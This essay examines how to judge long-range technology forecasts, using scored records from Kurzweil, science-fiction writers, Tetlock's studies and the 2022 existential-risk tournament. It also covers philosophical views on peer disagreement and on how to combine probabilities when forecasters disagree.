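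The reply also depends on forecasters expecting careful research to lead everyone to the same answer. That expectation is reasonable for next month's oil price but doubtful for transformative technology, since the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were still far apart after months of work. When forecasters disagree this much, a high reciprocal score may show only that someone knows how the others think.

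*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using these scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. The paper argues that even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, would have enormous expected value in lives saved, and this argument doesn't require forecasting a century ahead.

The tournament reduced the pressure to conform by also asking people for their own forecasts. Maya could then give 32% as her own forecast and 10% as her prediction of the others' forecasts. But on questions about the years after 2030, only the 10% would affect her score, so she would have no financial reason to work out whether 32% was right.

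## Do past results show whom to believe about distant change?

It is hard to tell from past forecasts of distant technology whom to believe about the decades ahead. Even when the forecast dates have passed, people can disagree widely about how accurate a forecaster was. Those who have checked the record of Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known forecasters, have put his accuracy at anything from 7% to 86%.

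Kurzweil is an American inventor who expects computers, medicine and much else to improve at an accelerating rate. He calculated the 86% himself, counting 127 of 147 forecasts as right, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Peter Diamandis, who repeated the figure in an article, had co-founded a training business with him, Singularity University. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that the business charged $15,000 for a nine-day course and that its credibility depended on Kurzweil's.

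### How one forecaster can score 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked nine volunteers to rate the 172 forecasts for 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them separately. In 2020 another 34 volunteers rated 105 forecasts for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. The programmer Dan Luu then scored the Wikipedia list of forecasts that Diamandis had cited as evidence for the 86% figure.

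| Judge | Forecasts | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same list | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24%, half of them only "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Some of these differences come from the forecasts themselves. Those for 2019 looked twice as far ahead as those for 2009, so we would expect more of them to fail. Wikipedia's list also left out some of Kurzweil's clearest successes and failures, including his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997, and his 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, which did not come true.

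But the two groups who judged the forecasts for 2009 still disagreed, so a forecaster's score also depends on who judges it. Kurzweil predicted that by the early 2000s, speech-to-text machines would let deaf people understand what others were saying. Such software existed in 2010 but made so many mistakes that Luu marked the forecast wrong. A judge who asked only whether the machines existed could have marked it right.

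Judges also have to decide where one forecast ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. If the volunteer had treated the sentence as a single forecast, Kurzweil would have had one failure and no success.

Another difficulty is that a forecast of an exact number can be close but still wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast missed by only about 4%.

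We can combine the judges' ratings in several ways. Of the 2019 volunteers' individual ratings, 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each forecast and found that only three of the 105 averages, or 3%, rounded to "true". His method is harsh because a few doubters can pull an average away from the end of the scale. By the same rule, only 32 forecasts counted as plainly false.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Whether Kurzweil's forecasts were acceptable is debatable, but every independent count supports the conclusion that he assessed them poorly.

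### Three science-fiction writers and two verdicts

Karnofsky took up the same question in 2022 because people often told him that forecasts of advanced AI weren't worth much, given how badly past thinkers had predicted the future. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but weren't famous for being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions the three writers had made outside their fiction.

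Arb spent about eight weeks on the project. It collected 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors scored each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous and rated how difficult it had been, from things already widely known to things no trend suggested. Arb also offered readers $5 for each mistake they found in its spreadsheet. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, about half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, as were about a third of Heinlein's.

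Karnofsky called this record "fine". He was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and hard to guess, but thought Heinlein's record was really bad. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that nobody would travel in time. Heinlein also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that they would have found one, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

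Luu reached the opposite conclusion about futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people who suited his conclusion, and the best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time. He also accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up in the forecasters' favor. Arb's contractors counted statements that something "may well" happen as correct predictions, while Luu left them out because nothing could prove them wrong. Karnofsky also excluded near misses from the percentages, while Luu counted them as misses.

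How a judge treats near misses can change a score a lot. Suppose that out of 100 predictions, 40 are right, 25 are wrong, 20 are near misses and 15 are too ambiguous to judge. If we drop the near misses and the ambiguous ones, the forecaster was right 40 times out of 65, or 62%. If we drop only the ambiguous ones and count the near misses as wrong, the figure is 40 out of 85, or 47%. Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge, a forecaster he admires, 4.5 out of 9 for predictions from 2004, but says that a judge who gave credit for getting the direction right would give Yegge 7 or 8.

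The two verdicts are closer than they sound. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score much better than the futurists on his list, even by stricter rules. Karnofsky was answering people who think that predicting the distant future is hopeless, so a record halfway between useless and impressive was enough. Luu wanted to know whose methods a person should rely on, which requires a much better record. Karnofsky also had an interest in the answer, since his organisation had spent thousands of hours on AI forecasts. He argues that this work makes those forecasts better than the writers' casual guesses, which may be true but can't be shown from the writers' record.

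### A hit rate without a baseline

Neither verdict can establish how good a 50% hit rate is, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won all 23 of his settled public bets, but Luu explains that he mostly waits for someone to make a rash claim and then bets against it. This method is good for exposing rash claims, but someone who follows it will never predict a drastic change until it is almost certain.

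Luu found that Kurzweil's successful predictions were mostly dull. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that no giant economic collapse would stop growth and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used in 2019. This weakens the defense that 7% is a respectable success rate for forecasts as bold as his, which works only if some of the successes were bold too.

To measure boldness properly, we need to know what other people expected at the time. A commenter on Armstrong's results proposed asking ordinary readers which of Kurzweil's new forecasts they agreed with, then comparing their record with his ten years later. Another commenter had marked agreement or disagreement beside each forecast when the book came out, and hoped to find the old copy. Expectations have to be recorded when the forecasts are made, because people who know what happened can't reliably say how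 surprising it would have seemed.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) looks at a list of 100 technical innovations published in 1967 by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, who thought them very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate the list. By their average rating, about 45% of the forecasts had come true. The experts were most impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and least impressed by those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

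We can't tell whether 45% beats what other experts of 1967 would have managed. But Kahn and Wiener, unlike the science-fiction writers, gave some idea of how confident they were. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on the list. Muehlhauser doubts they meant only that each item was fairly likely, because a second list contains "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The most likely items on that second list would have odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so the items on the first list should all be above that.

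If Kahn and Wiener had put exactly 83% on each of the 100 innovations, their Brier score would have been about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on each. So we can judge them badly overconfident without knowing how hard the innovations were to predict.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Few people wrote down probabilities for distant events decades ago. Philip Tetlock, whose team later ran the 2022 tournament, collected some as a sideline to a large study of political forecasting. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

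Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test. The 1997 group also considered 40 places where a border might move or a region might break away. Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that anyone could get a good score by always answering 0%. He counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 were experts on borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

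| Average over 5, 10 and 25 years | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: discrimination | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: discrimination | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders. The nuclear experts were about as well calibrated as the generalists, and did better almost entirely because they were better at telling which countries would test a weapon. They also beat a rule that always forecast the true overall frequency for each period, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On borders, the small difference between experts and generalists could easily have been due to chance. Errors also grew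 about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

The nuclear experts' advantage didn't depend on one country happening not to build a bomb. When Tetlock and colleagues counted Iran as having built one, the experts' lead grew slightly. When they also counted Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia, it shrank only a little.

The evidence is still weaker than it looks. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after 1988, and the statistical test counts the same countries again for each survey and each period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute their positive result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

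A possible reason for the difference is that a nuclear weapons programme takes many years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists can follow, whereas an unplanned war can move a border. Large fusion plants also take years to build in plain view. But the nuclear experts were predicting who would acquire a weapon that had existed since 1945, while forecasters of a transformative technology often have to judge whether anyone can build it at all.

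The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear war. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance of one by 2022 and the generalists 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better. But under Bayes' rule, 25 years without a war favour 11% over 18% by only 0.89 to 0.82, or about 1.09 to 1. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave nearly the same figures, 40% and 42%, so trusting the experts more would hardly change a reader's forecast.

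We can test whether a forecaster's figures fit together without waiting until 2097. If a country has a 20% chance of testing a bomb in any five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years didn't raise their figures enough for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, although the effect of expertise was not statistically significant. A forecaster might have good reason to think the risk will fall with time, so a departure from the formula is only a reason to ask for an explanation.

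### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a larger and more recent set of results, though they cover only about three years so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts tied overall on the first 38 questions, but with large errors in opposite directions.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
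|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | Much higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | Much higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | Higher than expected |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
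| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The first four rows show the probability each group gave to what happened, and the last two show median forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every row, so they were closer to the truth about AI and further from it about hydrogen and carbon capture. The results are consistent with specialists tending to be hopeful about their own field whether or not it is about to advance quickly, but six results are too few to establish this.

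The AI results favour the experts, but it is hard to say by how much. For each result, we can divide the probability the experts gave it by the probability the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But a general improvement in language models could have raised all four results at once. In that case, together they are little stronger evidence than a single result, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

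Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

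Participants still had some useful knowledge or skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the same questions, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. A rule that assumes no change will, by definition, miss every transformative technology, so its success shows mainly that most questions over three years don't involve one.

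### Too slow and too fast

Other forecasters had already underestimated AI in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI's scores on tests such as MATH. The actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. In 2026 the institute that ran the tournament reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating AI progress.

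A well-calibrated group should be surprised in both directions about equally often. These forecasters were repeatedly surprised in one direction, which suggests that they should have expected faster progress and still hadn't adjusted enough after several years. But all of this evidence concerns what AI systems can do on tests. It doesn't show that experts also underestimate how fast AI will change the economy. As the hydrogen forecasts illustrate, a technology can work and still stay expensive.

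*AI 2027* made the opposite error and predicted faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, it found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story, and it later raised the figure to about 75%. At a constant 65%, the events that the story places in October 2027, thirty months after its release, would happen after 46 months, in about February 2029. At a constant 75%, they would happen after 40 months, in about August 2028.

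Whether this is a good result depends on the scoring rule, as it did for Kurzweil. A judge like Luu would count a forecast that comes true a year late as wrong, though it would be mostly right on a measure of pace. Pace is the more useful measure for a government that wants to know whether it has three years to prepare or thirty, because a forecast that is a third too fast still gives a much better warning than a forecast of no change.

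The forecasters graded themselves, and they could choose which forecasts to count and how to convert them into a pace of progress. Kurzweil's 86% is a reason to be wary of self-grading. In this case the grade went against the forecasters' own story, which makes it somewhat more believable. Forecasters can also make their grading easier to check. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates as late as 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began reviewing them publicly each year, so anyone who disagrees with one of his marks can point to the entry.

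The grade also covers only the opening of *AI 2027*, before AI systems take over AI research. A scenario can describe its first year and a half fairly well and still be wrong about that later change.

### What a record can rule out

Nobody has yet been able to test properly whether people who are good at forecasting the next two years are also good at forecasting the next fifty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this an open problem. The tournament offers only an indirect test. If short-range skill carried over to long-range forecasts and one side were right about the long-range risks, we might expect the most accurate participants to lean towards that side. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

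That result leaves open whether skill carries over, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model to argue that even 100 questions are often too few to identify the best forecasters. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and one contestant always forecasts 50% while twenty others forecast 40% or 60% at random. Over 100 questions, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the twenty beats the contestant who always forecasts 50%. If luck affects the short-range scores this much, it could easily hide a modest link between skill and views about 2100.

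Tetlock's 25-year study gives some reason to think that a forecasting advantage can last, at least within a field. The nuclear experts did better than generalists over both short and long periods, and accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear weapons than on borders, where expertise had not helped to begin with. Before trusting specialists about 2050, it is therefore sensible to ask whether specialists in that field have ever beaten well-informed outsiders over five years. But two fields are too few to establish a general rule.

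Skill seems to carry over less reliably between fields. The superforecasters, whose reputation came mostly from questions about politics and economics, did worse than the experts on questions about AI but better on questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. Luu thinks that people who predict well usually know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. But he found his successful examples from memory, so he may have remembered people who were partly lucky. He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft and had excellent information about the computer industry but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

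A record is more useful for ruling things out. Kahn and Wiener's results show that their confidence shouldn't be taken at face value. If they had published a new list with the same confidence, a reader would have done better to expect about half of it to come true than nearly all of it. A reader could conclude this without knowing whether they were more accurate than their rivals.

A record of failed forecasts can also discredit the method behind them. In 2001 Kurzweil extended the trend in life expectancy and concluded that within about ten years, people's remaining life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In 2016 he expected this by 2029, about eighteen years later than he had first forecast. Paul Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s" in a later edition of his book when the great famines he had predicted didn't arrive. When the same reasoning produces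 a new date each time the old one passes, the next date deserves little trust. The event could still happen, but we would need another reason to expect it.

The superforecasters' record on AI makes their forecasts of slow progress less credible, but it casts much less doubt on their low estimates of the risk of extinction. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was only 1%, even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. A superforecaster who fully corrected for underestimating the speed of AI progress could therefore still think extinction very unlikely. To prove that wrong, we would need evidence about what advanced AI does once it exists, which test scores don't provide.

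Some of the next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

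## What should you believe when well-informed people still disagree?

Past results rarely show which of two forecasters to trust about the distant future. Each must still decide how to respond when the other, who is about as well informed and competent on the question, gives a very different probability. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and have argued for about twenty years over how much we should change our views when a peer disagrees.

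### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and both are confident. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right. Likewise, if two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, he thinks each should move towards the other's estimate.

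He does allow people to dismiss a peer's answer, but only for reasons independent of the disputed reasoning. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, a simple check would show that she had made a mistake. We can likewise dismiss a forecast that contradicts the forecaster's other forecasts. But Maya can't dismiss Tom's 6% for a fusion plant by 2035 on the grounds that the right answer is 32%, because that is what they disagree about.

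Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar position, the equal weight view, with a thought experiment. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You consider her as good a judge as you are, and nobody tells you the official results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were the better judge. It would be absurd to conclude this without checking a single result. Two people who have argued for years about technology in 2050 have no results to check either, so neither can assume that the other was usually wrong when they disagreed.

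Christensen challenges a reply that a forecaster might give, that the evidence permits both credences and so nobody has to move. In his example, two doctors disagree about a dangerously ill patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data slightly better. If the first doctor is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks she can't prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's way of weighing the evidence is just as good as hers. Similarly, someone who wants to shut down an industry because of a 20% risk that others put far lower has to believe that their own way of weighing theory against experience is better than the others'.

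### Following the evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence supports. He imagines two people who study the same evidence and reach credences of 80% and 20%. The evidence supports 20%, and the second person reached that figure for the right reasons. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly agrees that the first person should come down, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far.

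Splitting the difference could also make a bad forecast seem reasonable. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and reach 70% and 90%. After comparing estimates, they settle on 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view even though neither had a good reason for going that high. This could easily happen among enthusiasts who all overrate the same prototype, or critics who all overrate the same setback.

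Kelly doesn't think that reading the evidence correctly generally entitles people to ignore peers who disagree. He describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, all of whom call it unsound. She should become less confident, because the independent judgement of so many competent people is evidence too. On Kelly's total evidence view, what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and how other people judged it.

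This is probably a better account of what an ideal forecaster would believe, but it is hard to apply during a dispute, because the person who has misread the evidence also thinks they are following it. Many people who use forecasts never see the evidence. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people hold credences of 20% and 80% can reasonably settle on 50%. A minister with ten minutes and two advisers is close to that position, but the advisers, who have seen the evidence, are not.

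The equal weight view also has a problem when applied to itself. If Elga considers Kelly a peer on the subject of disagreement, he should move towards Kelly's view that people needn't always split the difference. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this can produce incoherent advice. He recommends moving towards peers' views on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception matters little to most forecasters, since they mostly disagree about technologies such as reactors or computers.

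### Are the opponents really peers?

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, doubts that people with opposing views on complicated questions often know each other to be peers. They would have to disagree about the same claim, have the same evidence, be equally good at assessing it, and have good reason to think all of this is true. King imagines two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep logs to make sure they work equal hours. Even they have different evidence if we count their intuitions as evidence.

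Forecasters who disagree are rarely that evenly matched. In the 2023 project on AI risk, many of the concerned participants had worked on the subject for years, while most of the sceptics were generalists. King says the most straightforward way to judge whether someone is equally reliable is to look at their track record, but that such records are often hard to find. Nobody has a long record of forecasting technology several decades ahead.

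King warns that this isn't a reason to ignore disagreement, because uncertainty about who is better placed to judge also casts doubt on a belief. Suppose Maya can't tell whether Tom is a better or worse judge of construction schedules than she is. She thinks he is right in either 70% or 30% of their disagreements, and that the two are equally likely. She should then expect him to be right half the time, just as if she knew he was her peer. To give his view less weight than her own, she needs a reason to think he is the worse judge.

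### When the whole subject is in dispute

People often think an opponent is less likely than they are to be right, because they disagree with that opponent about many related questions. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent, well informed and honest. But they have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be less likely than her to get the answer right. She therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on this question, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

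It seems unfair for Ann to rate Beth's judgement lower because Ann assumes her own answers to the related questions are correct. But Elga thinks that if Ann sets all of those questions aside, she no longer has a definite opinion of Beth's judgement, so the equal weight view gives her no answer. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she has also set aside the question of whether this makes someone a better judge of ethics.

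The two sides in the AI project were in much the same position. They disagreed about how quickly the world usually changes, whether the extinction of other species is a useful comparison, and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A concerned participant who set aside only the final probability would still think the sceptics wrong about all three. If she set those aside too, she would need some other way to judge the sceptics. Most of them were superforecasters with excellent short-range records, but people also disagree about how useful such records are for judging forecasts of unprecedented technology. A sceptic would have the same difficulty using the concerned participants' expertise to judge them, since people who know how an AI system works may not be good at predicting its effects.

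If forecasters defer only to people they consider peers, they will mostly defer to people who already agree with them. Elga accepts that his view has this effect. Each camp could then become more uniform without moving closer to the other. He replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that people who disagree about one part of a subject often agree about others. Both groups in the AI project, for example, expected AI to overtake human thinking this century, which gives each side some reason to take the other seriously.

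The fusion dispute is much closer to the restaurant case. Maya and Tom accept the same facts and the same definition of success, and mostly disagree about how long it takes to build a new kind of power plant and make it work. Either could set that question aside and still consider the other a good judge, so both should move a long way from 32% and 6%. For the AI dispute, the equal weight view may not determine how far anyone should move. But that doesn't justify keeping the same forecast with full confidence, because someone with no neutral reason to think their own judgement is better is in the uncertain position King describes.

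### Can argument settle a deep disagreement?

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that reasoning can't settle some disagreements, which he called "deep disagreements." An argument normally works because both sides share a background of beliefs and practices, including ways of telling good reasons from bad ones. If they disagree about that background, neither side can offer a reason that the other has to accept.

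Lavorerio's *Cognitive peerhood, epistemic disdain, and affective polarisation* lists the signs philosophers use to recognise deep disagreements. The two sides hold conflicting views and offer each other reasons, but the dispute lasts a long time and spreads to many related questions, including what counts as evidence. One example is Jed Smock, a preacher who toured American campuses in the 1970s. He thought students had to know the Bible before they could reason against it, while they wanted him to give reasons for trusting it. He attributed their heckling to sin, while they thought he preached out of ego. Lavorerio argues that deep disagreement pushes people towards this kind of contempt even if they argue in good faith. Forecasters who accuse each other of panic or complacency may be doing something similar.

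Some philosophers reject Fogelin's conclusion. Harvey Siegel argues that people can question and defend even their most basic assumptions with reasons, and denies that there are any deep disagreements. Ben Martin argues that logicians can give each other compelling reasons even when they dispute whether a contradiction can ever be true, which seems as deep as a disagreement could be. Klemens Kappel accepts that some disagreements are deep and concludes that neither side has to change its credence. Normally a peer's disagreement suggests that we may have made a mistake, but he thinks it loses this force when the disagreement is deep. This seems too generous, since it would also let someone with terrible standards keep their credence unchanged.

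Most forecasting disputes are not deep in Fogelin's sense, because both sides accept that events will settle them. By January 2036, Maya and Tom should be able to agree on whether a fusion plant met their standard, while Smock and the students had no such test. The AI dispute looks deeper, since it has lasted for years and the two sides disagree about how much weight theoretical arguments deserve as evidence. But the participants in the 2023 project could name events that would change their minds.

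Events only partly settle these disagreements, though, because a single outcome can't show which of two probabilities was more reasonable. And if the forecasters most worried about extinction are right, no one will survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

### There is more than one middle

People who agree to give each other's estimates equal weight still have to decide how to combine them. Kelly takes the equal weight view to mean ordinary averaging, so an agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% chance and an atheist who gives it 10% should both move to 30%. Elga warns that his view doesn't always call for averaging. The choice of method makes little difference when the estimates are 55% and 45%, but it matters a great deal when they are 20% and 0.12%, the median estimates of AI risk that the concerned participants and the sceptics gave at the end of their project.

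The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. Written as single numbers, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012:

*√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or a probability of about 1.7%*

The arithmetic mean makes sense if we think one of the two forecasters has the right probability but have no idea which. If 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be right, their average is about 10%. The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that the first working fusion plant by 2040 will use magnets and a 10% chance that it will use lasers, while another gives 10% and 30%. Both put the chance of one or the other at 40%. The arithmetic mean is 20% for each design, which keeps the total at 40%, but the geometric method gives about 18% for each,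 which lowers the total to 36%.

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether forecasters combine their estimates before or after a shared update by Bayes' rule. Suppose both forecasters learn something they agree is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise from 20% and 0.12% to about 71% and 1.2%, which have an arithmetic mean of 36%. If they had instead averaged their original estimates to get 10% and then updated, they would have reached 53%. The geometric method gives 15% in either order. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the worried forecaster thought the new evidence was more likely to appear, and so should now get more weight. Adjusting the weights for this gives 53% in either order, but we have to keep adjusting them as evidence arrives.

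The two methods also treat extreme forecasts differently. If the sceptic had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric method would give only 0.05%. The geometric method's heavy dependence on differences between tiny probabilities is a serious weakness here, because people's answers about such probabilities can change enormously with the wording of the question. The arithmetic mean seems more suitable for the AI dispute, in which the two sides have rival pictures of how the world works, but only for someone who thinks each picture is equally likely to be right.

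Either method can go wrong if we don't know how much information the forecasters share. Suppose two engineers start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that favours success by 4 to 1, so both reach 80%. Their combined evidence favours success by 16 to 1, which should take them to 94%, but both methods give 80%. That answer would be right only if they had found the same evidence.

Copied opinions cause the opposite problem. If the forecaster at 20% persuades ten colleagues with an argument that the sceptic has already heard, there are eleven forecasts of 20% and one of 0.12%. The arithmetic mean then rises from 10% to 18%, and the geometric method's result from 1.7% to 14%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Elga accepts that the views of 99 peers should far outweigh one's own, but only if the peers reached those views independently.

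### Acting without agreeing

People don't always need to agree on a probability before they act. Suppose two advisers put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 20% and 0.12%, and agree that it would cost $10 trillion. Laboratory inspections would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance by a tenth, which would save more than $1 billion in expected damage on either estimate. Spare vaccine factories would cost $200 billion and prevent half of the damage if the pandemic came, so their expected savings would exceed their cost only on the higher estimate.

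| Chance of the pandemic | Expected saving from inspections (cost: $1 billion) | Expected saving from factories (cost: $200 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, first adviser | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10%, arithmetic mean | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| 1.7%, geometric mean of odds | $17 billion | $85 billion |
| 0.12%, second adviser | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |

The inspections are worth paying for if the chance is above 0.1%, so both advisers should support them. The factories are worth paying for only if it is above 4%, so the advisers should disagree about them. A minister who gives the two advisers equal weight can't resolve this disagreement by averaging their estimates, because the arithmetic mean is above 4% and the geometric mean is below it.

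The agreement on inspections is also fragile. The second adviser's expected saving is only $200 million more than the cost, so she would change her mind if the inspections cost a quarter more or delayed useful medical research. In a dispute over a cheap precaution, it is therefore worth working out each side's threshold before spending more time on the probability. The probability can still decide a dispute over an expensive one.

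### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to the question of when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that when experts persistently disagree, we should spread our credence over a wide range of dates. Being confident in a narrow range means thinking it very unlikely that any of the peers who disagree sees the matter more clearly, but Ord says this happens half the time.

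Ord points out that many of the experts are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI is from three to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

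The first argument depends on the experts being peers, which Elga and King give us reason to doubt. The second doesn't, because Kokotajlo's forecast is wide even if we ignore everyone who disagrees with him. But two wide forecasts can still differ a lot. Kokotajlo thinks expert-level AI is about as likely as not to arrive by 2030, while Ord gives only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. They have somewhat different technologies in mind, but the gap is large enough to affect people's plans.

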